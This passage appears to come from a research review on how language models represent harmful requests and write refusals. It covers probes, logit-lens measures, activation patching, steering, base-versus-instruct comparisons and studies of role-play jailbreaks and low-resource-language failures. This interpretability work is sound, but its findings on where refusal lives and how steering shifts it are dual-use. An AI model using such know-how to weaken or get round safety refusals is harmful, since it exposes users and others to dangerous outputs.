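The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with harmless ones that closely match their sentence structure. Weng and colleagues examined the instruct models' updates at the position where the models predict the first token of the answer.

Their first measure is the AUROC of a linear probe trained on the update itself instead of the whole state. A high value means that the update carries information about harm, but the stream may already contain the same information. The second measure, the *separability gain*, therefore compares probes on the state $x$ before and after the block adds its update $u$:

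$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}[x + u] - \text{AUROC}[x]$$

The third measure uses the logit lens to see whether a state favours the opening words of a refusal or of an answer. Let $R$ be a set of eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and $C$ a set of eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". If $z_t(x)$ is the lens's score for token $t$, the *refusal evidence* in the state is

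$$E(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

This is the logarithm of a ratio, the total probability of the refusal tokens divided by that of the compliance tokens.

An update's *refusal writing* is the change it makes to the refusal evidence, $E(x+u) - E(x)$. A block that raised refusal evidence equally for every prompt would have high refusal writing without responding to harm. The fourth measure is therefore the average refusal writing on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

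In the following invented example, an MLP block acts on one harmful and one harmless prompt, and each token set has only two members.

| Prompt | State | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | Refusal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Before the MLP | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | After the MLP | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Harmless | Before the MLP | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| | After the MLP | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

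The block adds 4 units of refusal evidence for the harmful prompt and 1 for the harmless prompt. This multiplies the ratio of the probability of refusal words to that of compliance words by about 55 for the harmful prompt and 2.7 for the harmless one.

With a chat template, every prompt has the same embedding at the last position, so these gaps, summed over all the blocks, equal the difference in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless prompts after the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the MLP blocks contribute 12.32 to that sum and the attention blocks contribute −0.05.

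### Harm in the attention updates, refusal words in the MLP updates

In all 36 models, attention updates had a higher average probe AUROC across layers than MLP updates. The difference narrowed with depth. Early attention updates produced most of the separability gain, while MLP updates left separability about the same or slightly reduced it.

The architecture guarantees part of this result, since any difference between prompts at the last template token has to enter through attention.

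Weng and colleagues' results also leave open how much MLPs contribute to recognising harm. They show which kind of block delivers the information to the last position, but a different kind may have computed it. An MLP could compute the harmful meaning at the words of the request, as in the earlier example about a hospital patient, and an attention head could then copy the result to the last position. A probe there would find the information in the attention update.

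The sample is small, too. The probes were trained on 70 of the prompt pairs and tested on the other 30, so an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04. The 36 comparisons also aren't independent, because every model was tested on the same 30 pairs.

MLP blocks contributed more in total than attention blocks to writing the refusal in all 18 instruct models, the reverse of the order for recognising harm. The largest contributions came near the end of the network.

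This result could depend on the choice of words, so Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement in three models with three other vocabularies. One vocabulary had "I" as its only refusal token, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and the other two used tokens that distinguished the models' actual refusals from their answers. Including the original vocabulary, the MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and vocabulary. The exception was Qwen3 8B with the longest list of tokens taken from replies, where attention wrote 7.7 and the MLPs 7.2.

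### What differs between base and instruct models

Probes on the updates did not become systematically more accurate after *post-training*, the step from base to instruct model. The accuracy gap between probes on attention updates and probes on MLP updates grew, but mainly because the MLP probes became worse at detecting harm.

Refusal writing changed much more. The MLP total rose in all 18 pairs, and the attention total rose in 12. The table gives three further measures. The first divides the writing of blocks that favour compliance on harmful prompts by the writing of blocks that favour refusal. A value above 1 means the blocks work against refusal overall. The second compares positive writing on the refusal vocabulary with positive writing on 16 control vocabularies of random tokens.

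| Measure | MLP, base | MLP, instruct | Attention, base | Attention, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative writing divided by positive | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Writing relative to control vocabularies | 1.10 | 4.20 | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Median share of positive writing in the final quarter | 23% | 64% | – | – |

In base models, MLPs contribute hardly more to refusal words than to random ones. The final quarter of the network makes about a quarter of the positive contribution, as it would if the contribution were spread evenly across the layers.

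This comparison changes the prompt format along with the training, and a base model is unlikely to predict "Sorry" or "Sure" after a bare prompt. When Weng and colleagues checked six pairs, they gave both models the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and measured at the final colon.

| Model | MLP writing, base | MLP writing, instruct | Final-quarter share, base | Final-quarter share, instruct |
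|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

MLP writing still increased in every pair, though only slightly in Qwen3.5, while the final quarter's share increased in just two pairs. The evidence that post-training strengthens MLP writing is therefore fairly strong, but much of the rise from 23% to 64% may come from the chat format. The plain-text format may also affect the results, because instruct models have learned to refuse inside a template. In Llama, MLP writing was only half as strong without the template.

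### When the writing happens in a reasoning model

Six of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models can write out their reasoning before answering. With this mode on, Weng and colleagues took measurements at six points: the start of the assistant's turn; the start of the reasoning; a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through it; and just before the answer.

Probes could detect harm at all six points, though their AUROC fell during the reasoning and recovered at the answer. The MLPs' writing of refusal stayed weak throughout the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was 13.9, so the jump doesn't require reasoning.

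The model may already have decided whether to refuse during its reasoning, even though the writing is weak there. The measure is based on words that open a reply, such as "Sorry", which are unlikely to come next halfway through a sentence of reasoning, whatever the model is going to do. A model could write "this request is dangerous and I should decline" and still have low refusal evidence at most of those words. The experiment shows when the model prepares the opening words of a refusal, which may be later than when it decides to refuse.

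Two studies of reasoning models attribute a larger role to attention at this stage. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also finds an abrupt change at the template tokens just before the answer, but in this case the refusal signal drops. It links the drop to a small fraction of attention heads whose contributions correlate negatively with refusal. Such heads might help explain why attention's total contribution in the Qwen models was slightly negative (median −1.5) with reasoning off.

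In that mode, the template still contains an empty reasoning span. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that attend strongly to this span on harmful prompts. It reports that refusal depends on these heads more than on random ones, and that most of the influential heads are in lower layers.

### Swapping updates between harmful and harmless prompts

Probe accuracy and refusal evidence are both readouts, so Weng and colleagues used activation patching to test whether single updates affect the reply. They copied one block's update from the run on a harmful prompt into the run on the matching harmless prompt, and vice versa, then measured the refusal evidence after the last layer.

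Replacing an attention or MLP update with the corresponding update from another prompt generally moved the final refusal evidence towards that of the other prompt. The effect of attention updates was most visible in the middle and later layers, deeper than the layers where attention produced most of the separability gain. The updates that first make harm readable at the last position may therefore not be the ones that most influence the reply.

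A second test asked whether the influence of attention passes through later MLP blocks. For each model, the researchers chose a run of attention layers where probes did well and a run of MLP layers where sustained refusal writing first appeared after them. They compared three runs on the same harmless prompt:

1. an unmodified run, with final refusal evidence $E_0$;
2. a run with the attention updates from the harmful prompt, giving $E_1$;
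3. the same swap, but with the chosen MLP updates reset to their values in the unmodified run, giving $E_2$.

The share of the effect that the reset removes is

$$\frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1 - E_0}$$

The share would be 100% if the attention updates acted entirely through the chosen MLPs, and zero if they did not act through them at all.

The first two columns of the table give this share for the chosen MLP layers and for an equal number of later MLP layers picked at random. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers used 50 prompt pairs to choose the layers and the other 50 to evaluate them. These two columns combine both directions of the swap.

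| Model | Chosen MLPs | Random later MLPs | Chosen MLPs, new pairs | Attention at the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 49% | 27% | −15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 30% | 79% | −35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 74% | 83% | 19% |

The last two columns are good evidence for the claim about MLPs. Resetting attention at the same depth removed little of the effect, and in two models it made the effect larger. The replies changed accordingly, with Gemma refusing 14 of the 100 harmless prompts in the unmodified run, 58 after the attention swap and 16 after the MLP reset.

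The evidence for particular MLP layers is weaker. In Gemma, random later layers did nearly as well, and in Llama, three of the five random layers were also in the chosen set. Choosing Llama's layers with half as many prompts moved the run from layers 14–18 to 22–23 and lowered the share to 27%. In Qwen3.5 9B, the reset removed only 19% of the effect, and the swap hadn't increased refusals. Behaviour also changed little in the reasoning configurations.

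The test also does not show that the swapped attention updates carried information about harm. They came from layers about 35% to 60% of the way through these three models, where a signal to refuse may already exist, as it did in the Llama 2 heads that *Refusal mechanisms* identified.

### Late words and a mid-network direction

Most of the refusal directions in the previous section came from the middle of the network, whereas Weng and colleagues find that layers near the end contribute most to writing the refusal. Both can be true if the network first forms an abstract signal and later converts it into words.

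Suppose that moving a state along the direction $w$ raises the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words, and that $v$ is perpendicular to $w$. On harmful prompts, attention in layer 12 adds $v$, and an MLP in layer 30 adds a multiple of $w$ when $v$ is present. Ignoring the rescaling step, adding $v$ does not directly change the relative scores of the two sets of words, so the refusal-writing measure gives layer 12 a score of zero and attributes the whole effect to layer 30. But a difference in means at layer 13 would find $v$, and adding $v$ to the state of a harmless prompt would produce a refusal.

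Using the unembedding to convert activations into vocabulary scores inherently favours late layers, because signals have to take the form of output words there. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ranks attention heads and MLPs by their effects on refusal directions, and uses vocabulary scores only as an aid to interpretation.

The choice of readout can even reverse the apparent roles of attention and MLPs. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, took a mid-network refusal direction $r$ in each of four models and asked which earlier blocks had assembled it. If $\Delta_c$ is a block's average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones, the block's contribution is

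$$\alpha_c = \frac{\Delta_c \cdot r}{|r|^2}$$

In all four models, the largest single contributions came from attention blocks. MLP contributions were smaller and spread over more layers, and two MLPs in Qwen3 4B wrote against the direction. This fits the two-stage account, in which attention assembles the abstract signal and MLPs later express it. However, Siu and colleagues analysed more MLPs than attention blocks (nine against two in Phi-4 Mini), so the small MLP contributions may still add up to a large share. The analysis also stops at the layer where $r$ was found, so it leaves out the late MLPs.

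Other work on attention heads supports the first stage. Once a head's attention weights are fixed, its output is a linear function of the states it reads. If $M$ is the product of the head's two matrices, then

$$r \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\top} r) \cdot x$$

so $M^{\top} r$ is the direction in an earlier state that this head would turn into the refusal direction. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses this relation to trace a mid-layer refusal direction back through the heads of earlier layers. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight heads that write most strongly to their refusal direction and found that these normally attend to the user's instruction. When added text got the model to comply, the same heads attended to that text instead and wrote less.

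The data from Weng and colleagues also suggest that some conversion into words begins before the final quarter of the network. In six of the eight models for which they list the layers, the first sustained MLP writing after the chosen attention layers begins between 45% and 75% of the way through.

### Moving trained weights into another model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied weights instead of activations. They took two pairs of models with the same architecture, where only one model in each pair had safety training, and copied selected weights from that model into the other.

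Copying the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights in every comparison. In the larger test, on one model pair, the recipient refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts with the new MLP weights and 8 with the new attention weights. For 100 harmless prompts, the counts were 33 and 2. The two original models disagreed on all of these prompts, so the figures aren't refusal rates for ordinary use.

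MLPs contain far more weights than attention blocks, though (about four times as many in Llama 3.1 8B), so part of the difference may come from copying more of the trained model. MLP weights also act at every token, including the words of the request, so copying them could improve the model's ability to recognise harm as well as to write refusals.

Zong and colleagues emphasise the middle of the network because MLP layers 8 to 11 transferred the most refusal when copied first. But in the larger test, copying only those four layers produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 61 for all the MLP layers. Copying both attention and MLP weights in the second half of the network produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half. For this model pair, the trained changes seem to be spread widely across the network, with a modest peak in the middle.

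### When role-play separates harm from refusal

If recognising harm and writing a refusal are separate stages, a model should recognise some prompts as harmful without writing a refusal. Weng and colleagues score harm recognition by the average probe output over the chosen attention layers, and refusal writing by its average over the chosen MLP layers. Among harmful prompts that models often complied with, some groups scored low on both, while others had a higher harm score but weak refusal writing. Safe XSTest prompts that models refused scored higher on both than those they answered, but still had lower harm scores than plainly harmful requests.

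Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied harmful requests placed in a role-play setting. They matched each request with a harmless one on the same topic and computed the difference in means twice, with and without the role-play. If $r$ is the difference without role-play and $\delta$ the difference with it, the fraction that survives is

$$\frac{\delta \cdot r}{|r|^2}$$

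When role-play led a model to answer a request it had refused, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained in the later layers at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the template tokens that open the reply. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at those template tokens. These results come from the three models that had enough prompts of both kinds. They resemble what Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found for harmful prompts that models accept.

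In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues then replaced the outputs of individual blocks at the template tokens. Both groups of attention heads and one MLP influenced whether the model refused, though that MLP was not among the late ones where most refusal writing occurs. They also checked whether any of these parts acts through another, but holding the heads at their original outputs left the MLP's effect unchanged. They therefore claim that each part influences refusal but do not claim a pathway between them, which is more cautious than Weng and colleagues' position. Moving the states back towards refusal also made two of the models refuse many more harmless requests, so the edited states don't carry a signal specific to harm.

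### Tracing a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies so far treat each block as a unit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke the MLPs of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into smaller parts by training a replacement with 30 million *features*, most of them inactive on any given prompt. They labelled features by the text that activates them. For a particular prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token. The result is a graph of steps from the prompt to the first word of the reply.

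When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which then activate features for harmful requests in general. The features for harmful requests make Claude more likely to begin its response with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

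To see whether this structure was general, Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular harms were active mostly in ordinary text. They fed into general features for harmful requests, which were active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Refusal features lay deeper in the model. Sets of features trained on pretraining data alone contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that pretraining produces many separate representations of harm and that later training connects them to a general one that leads to refusal.

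The graphs add detail to the two-stage account by showing several steps of increasing generality between the topic and the refusal. They can't show what attention does, because the method takes the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. The method also represents the intermediate steps as MLP features by design. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

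One of their experiments shows that attention matters too. When the model wrote the word "bomb" in response to a prompt that disguised its subject, the features for harmful requests at first activated only weakly. Strengthening a "make a bomb" feature at that word activated them and could make the model refuse immediately, but only if the attention patterns could change in response. Strengthening features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%. To refuse, the model evidently had to combine the subject with the act of requesting it.

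*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a similar order in the open model Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders and three prompts that the model normally answered but was close to refusing. Strengthening a latent for infectious diseases on a prompt about a laboratory experiment made the model refuse, and the refusal was about infectious disease.

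## What pretraining provides and what safety training adds

An instruct model starts from a base model's weights, so it may inherit the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts instead of learning it from examples of refusals. Safety training could still sharpen the distinction, move it to another direction in hidden-state space, or make the reply depend on it.

Two earlier results suggest that safety training mainly changes the connection between a model's representation of harm and its refusals. Zhou and colleagues traced ethical concepts to pretraining, and Weng and colleagues found that post-training strengthened the writing of refusals in all 18 model pairs without systematically improving harm probes. But both teams fitted new classifiers to each model. A refitted classifier will detect the distinction wherever training has moved it, so its accuracy can't show whether the base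 model's representation was preserved. A more direct test is to fit a direction on the base model and apply it, unchanged, to the instruct model.

### Carrying a direction from base to instruct

Llorente-Saguer ran this test on four small model pairs, using the difference in means with max pooling over bare prompts. The table compares the base model's direction with the instruct model's own, both scored on the instruct model's hidden states at the same layer.

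| Family | Angle between the directions | AUROC: base / own | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms: base / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 / 0.975 | 59.7% / 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 / 0.987 | 81.5% / 82.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 / 0.988 | 75.4% / 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 / 0.979 | 17.5% / 75.1% |

In three model families, the base model's direction came within 0.010 AUROC of the instruct model's own direction. It also transferred well in larger Qwen3.5 models, losing at most 0.008 AUROC in models of up to 9 billion parameters. However, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 90.7% to 81.3% in the 4-billion-parameter model.

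Gemma 3 is the exception, with the base model's direction catching only 17.5% of the instruct model's harmful prompts. A general shift in scores can't explain the drop, because the threshold was set on the instruct model's own harmless prompts. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.922 would correspond to catching about 37% of harmful prompts. The much lower figure suggests that some harmless prompts score unusually high along the base direction. The instruct model's direction transferred just as poorly to the base model, catching 17.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 70.6% for the base model's own direction.

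Llorente-Saguer describes this as a rotation of the harm direction and leaves its cause open. "Rotation" may be too strong a word. Suppose training leaves the old difference $\delta$ in place and adds a perpendicular difference $e$:

$$\delta' = \delta + e, \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{|e|}{|\delta|}$$

An angle of 73 degrees then requires an $e$ about 3.3 times as long as $\delta$, and $\delta$ itself does not have to rotate. The AUROCs fit this account reasonably well. Along the base direction, the AUROC was 0.969 in the base model and 0.922 in the instruct model, which corresponds to a fall from 2.6 to 2.0 standard deviations between the class averages. Training apparently preserved most of the original separation and added a larger one along a different direction.

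Bare prompts probably make transfer easier because they lack the chat format in which the instruct model learned to refuse. Max pooling also draws on the words of the request, without giving special weight to the template tokens where much of the evidence locates refusal.

### Harm directions across OLMo's training

Comparing a finished base model with its instruct version covers only two points in training. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace used 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer, Ai2, publishes intermediate versions. They took harmful prompts from seven categories of the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each category as the difference in means between 1,000 of its prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts.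 They also computed a general direction from a mixture of all seven categories.

All the directions came from layer 15, where the general direction had the highest AUROC in the final instruct model. Choosing the layer this way may favour later checkpoints, since an early checkpoint might separate the prompts better at another layer.

On held-out prompts from the same sources, AUROC was very high even before training, when the weights were random. An untrained network gives different words different vectors, even though it has no concept of harm. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in new vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. AUROC for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained model, so the rewriting evidently left other cues in place.

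Maruyama and Pace got more sensible results with the cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security*, which replace the harmful content but keep the rest of the sentence. With these prompts, the untrained model scored near chance, and AUROC generally rose with training. Pretraining therefore adds something that random weights don't provide, but it may only be a grouping of words such as "bomb" and "poison", which appear in the harmful prompts and not in the cleaned ones. Tsatsos's probes on base models are better evidence for a representation of the whole request, because they separated prompts that shared alarming words.

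To find out when the directions become stable, Maruyama and Pace tested the direction from each checkpoint on the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked during pretraining but less well after it. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked through the rest of pretraining and in the post-trained models, and directions from the post-trained models worked on checkpoints as early as about step 80,000. That step falls in the first tenth of the first stage of pretraining, which lasts at least 900,000 steps. But the test used the original prompts, which even the untrained model could separate by their wording, so step 80,000 may be when the way the model represents words becomes stable rather than when a concept of harm appears.

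The cosines between the checkpoints' directions form three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the finished base model, and everything after it. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example conversations. Later preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies, changed the directions little. Every harm category followed nearly the same pattern, and the average harmless state changed together with the harmful ones, so much of the change seems to affect the hidden states in general.

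*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tracks a related representation in the same model, a three-dimensional space of directions that separate moral from neutral text. The cosine between this space and the finished base model's version rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT lowered the cosine to 0.757, an angle of about 40 degrees, and it stayed there through preference training and reinforcement learning. The cosine alone can't establish the paper's claim that the change is a single rigid rotation, because adding a new component to each direction, as in the Gemma calculation, could lower the cosine by the same amount.

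Comparing checkpoints shows when a representation appears, but not which training data produced it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining. Models trained on more of it classified toxic text better and represented toxicity in a way that was less entangled with other features. They initially produced more toxic text, but later interventions reduced it more easily. This advantage may shrink if the data contains too much toxic material. The experiment shows that the content of pretraining can affect how easily later training controls a behaviour, although it studied toxic text rather than harmful requests.

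### Refusal before and after post-training

Refusal directions transfer less well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two models trained from it: Meta's instruct model and a separate SFT model trained on the Tülu 3 instruction data. The truthfulness directions, studied for comparison, were very similar in all three models. A truthfulness probe from the base model classified the trained models' states with accuracy within four percentage points of that of the trained models' own probes.

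The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had a very low cosine similarity with those of the trained models. Du and colleagues then added each direction to the hidden states of 100 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of replies that began with a refusal.

| Model | No steering | Base direction | SFT direction | Instruct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
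| Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction doesn't transfer effectively to either trained model. This conclusion clearly holds for the instruct model but is too strong for the SFT model, which refused 85% of harmless prompts with the base direction added. However, the base direction was not necessary for refusal in either model, so their ordinary refusals must rely on something else.

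The 98% in the last row is striking because the instruct model was not trained from the SFT model. Two separate rounds of post-training produced directions that work almost interchangeably on harmless prompts. The shared base model may constrain where refusal develops, or the two training sets may contain similar refusals. The second explanation would fit Labunets's finding that repeated opening words help shape the refusal direction.

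The base model's "refusal direction" may have transferred poorly for other reasons. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, compared with 98% for the instruct model, so its direction mostly reflects the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that it treats similarly. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token position and added each vector without rescaling it. A shorter vector, or one from a different layer, could have a weaker effect even if it pointed the right way.

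*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* makes a more controlled comparison in OLMo 3, at the layer where the instruct model's refusal direction is defined. The cosine between that direction and its base-model precursor is 0.155 (an angle of 81 degrees). For random vectors with the covariance of real hidden states, the cosine is below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the two directions are related, but only weakly. Directions fitted to separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise is not the main reason the cosine is low. Over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the precursor settled into its final form, but its cosine with the later refusal direction never rose above 0.155.

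### Refusals by base models

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that chat training mostly reinforces a refusal mechanism already present in the base model. The base models tested refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the chat models refused 90% and 3%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a vector taken from the chat model also induced refusal in the base model.

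This result is compatible with a low cosine. Suppose the base model refuses when its state moves far enough along its own direction, and the chat model's vector has a cosine of 0.155 with that direction but is 6.5 times as long as the base model's vector. The chat vector's component along the base direction is about as long as the base vector, so adding either vector to the base model has the same effect on refusal. The base vector may still have little effect in the chat model if refusal there now depends mainly on a new direction. Transfer from chat to base therefore doesn't establish that both models refuse in the same way.

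It is also unclear how much of the 48% comes from ordinary web text, because recent base models may have learned from conversations in which chatbots refuse. Qwen2's pretraining data, for example, includes instructions and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Kissane and colleagues found evidence against the idea that chat training only reinforces existing refusals in LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT.

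Base models trained on older data can also refuse. Kissane and colleagues also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100% of them, though many of these were "incompetent refusals". A base model continues the kind of text it is given, so its refusal rate depends on how well the prompt evokes a character who would refuse.

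### Why an uncensored model can seem not to separate the prompts

One comparison seems to show that the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts depends on safety training. *HSF* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plotted hidden states for 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless versions of similar length written by GPT-3.5. The two classes separated in Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct but not in WizardLM-30B-Uncensored. The paper concludes that aligned models are much better at distinguishing harmful queries from harmless ones.

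Rewriting the harmful prompts was a useful control for length and format. But the comparison relies on PCA plots of the last token in the last layer and includes only one uncensored model, which is also about four times the size of the others.

In the last layer, the state largely reflects the coming reply. A model that answers every request may begin with the same words whether or not the request is harmful, while a safety-trained model refuses some prompts and answers others. The plots could therefore show this difference in replies even if both kinds of model represented harm equally well in earlier layers.

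A second problem is that a PCA plot shows harm only if harm accounts for enough of the variation. For two classes of equal size, with a gap $g$ between their averages and a standard deviation $\sigma$ within each, the variance along the harm direction is $\sigma^2 + g^2/4$. If the harm direction is unrelated to the other directions of variation, it appears in a two-dimensional plot only if its variance exceeds the second-largest of theirs. In the following invented example, $\sigma$ is 1, and two other directions, for topic and sentence form, have variances of 16 and 9.

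| Hidden state | Gap $g$ | AUROC along the harm direction | Variance along it | Rank in PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model, middle layer | 4 | 0.998 | 5 | Third |
| Uncensored model, last layer | 2 | 0.92 | 2 | Third |
| Safety-trained model, last layer | 10 | Above 0.999 | 26 | First |

The PCA plots would show harmful and harmless prompts completely mixed at both layers of the uncensored model and in two clear groups in the safety-trained model. But a supervised probe on the uncensored model's middle layer would separate the two kinds of prompts almost perfectly.

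Real models show a similar gap. In Llorente-Saguer's study, the leading component separated harmful from harmless prompts far less well than the difference in means did. That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the component came from harmless prompts alone, whereas Qian and colleagues fitted theirs to both classes. Averaged over Llorente-Saguer's four model families, variants that no longer refuse requests separated the prompts within 0.003 AUROC of the instruct models. Probing the middle layers would show whether the same is true of WizardLM.

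### What the connection to behaviour adds

Maruyama and Pace also tested whether harm directions from different stages of training affect the finished model. They added directions from six checkpoints to the hidden states of OLMo 3 Instruct, which refused about 31% of their mixture of harmful and harmless questions without an added direction. The earliest directions tended to make the output incoherent, and rescaling them didn't give reliable control over refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly but predictably. Even small amounts of the directions from post-training, which had much stronger effects, could greatly increase refusal.

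The instruct model can evidently respond to a direction that existed before refusal training. Maruyama and Pace suggest that alignment makes a model more sensitive to these directions. But part of the difference could come from orientation, because a vector at an angle $\theta$ to the most effective direction moves the state along that direction by only $\cos\theta$ times its length. Adding the same vector to the base and instruct models would measure sensitivity separately. Du and colleagues did this with the base refusal direction, and the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 59% to 85% in the SFT model but fell to 8% in the instruct model. Post-training can therefore make refusal depend on a different direction, as well as strengthen the response to an existing one.

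The evidence that safety training changes the connection between harm representations and refusal is much stronger than the evidence that it improves the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 21% to 98%, while harm probes are generally about as accurate on base models as on instruct models. The orientation of the harm direction also changes, by an amount that depends on the model family. It is still uncertain whether safety training improves the distinction for difficult requests, because base models already score around 0.98 on the usual prompt sets, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Fitting the same probes to base and instruct models on Schwarz's matched pairs, which keep the topic fixed, would leave more room to detect an improvement.

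## Whether the pattern holds across languages, personas and tool use

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from short English requests to a model in its default assistant role. Chat models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training data, under some personas and when they can use tools. In these settings, they may no longer represent the request as harmful, or they may represent it as harmful but still not refuse, a pattern that Jiachen Zhao and colleagues and the HARC study found for some English prompts.

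### Harmful requests in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each have more than 1%, the seven medium-resource languages have 0.1% to 1%, and the six low-resource languages, including Swahili and Khmer, have less than 0.1%. The test set for each language has 572 harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. They used Google Translate for the non-English versions.

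Aziz and colleagues computed the harm direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the final token, pooled over the ten high-resource languages. They took it from layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, where intervening on it affected refusal most. The same direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which the model refused few harmful prompts.

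They then used steering to restore refusal. To determine when to add the harm direction, they used a small classifier fitted to high-resource data and 64 labelled prompts in the target language. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful: high / medium / low | Harmful, low, with steering | Harmless, low: before / after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 / 74.4 / 28.8 | 62.7 | 13.5 / 20.2 |
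| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 / 92.5 / 70.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 / 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 69.8 / 32.5 | 48.0 | 5.9 / 6.5 |

On average, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages also scored lower along the harm direction, and refusal peaked only after a larger addition of that direction.

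Aziz and colleagues conclude that the gap arises more because models fail to act on harm than because they fail to represent it. But a weaker representation could produce similar figures. Suppose a model refuses whenever the harm score passes a fixed threshold, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. For refusal to fall from 87.9% to 43.9%, the average harmful score has to drop by 1.3 standard deviations. If the class averages start 3 standard deviations apart and the harmless average does not change, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.88. An AUROC above 0.85 is therefore consistent with a partial loss of recognition, though not a complete one.

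Models refused about 1% of harmless prompts in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones, which also suggests some loss. If translation had only lowered all the scores, this rate would have fallen. Some of these refusals may just be failures to handle the language.

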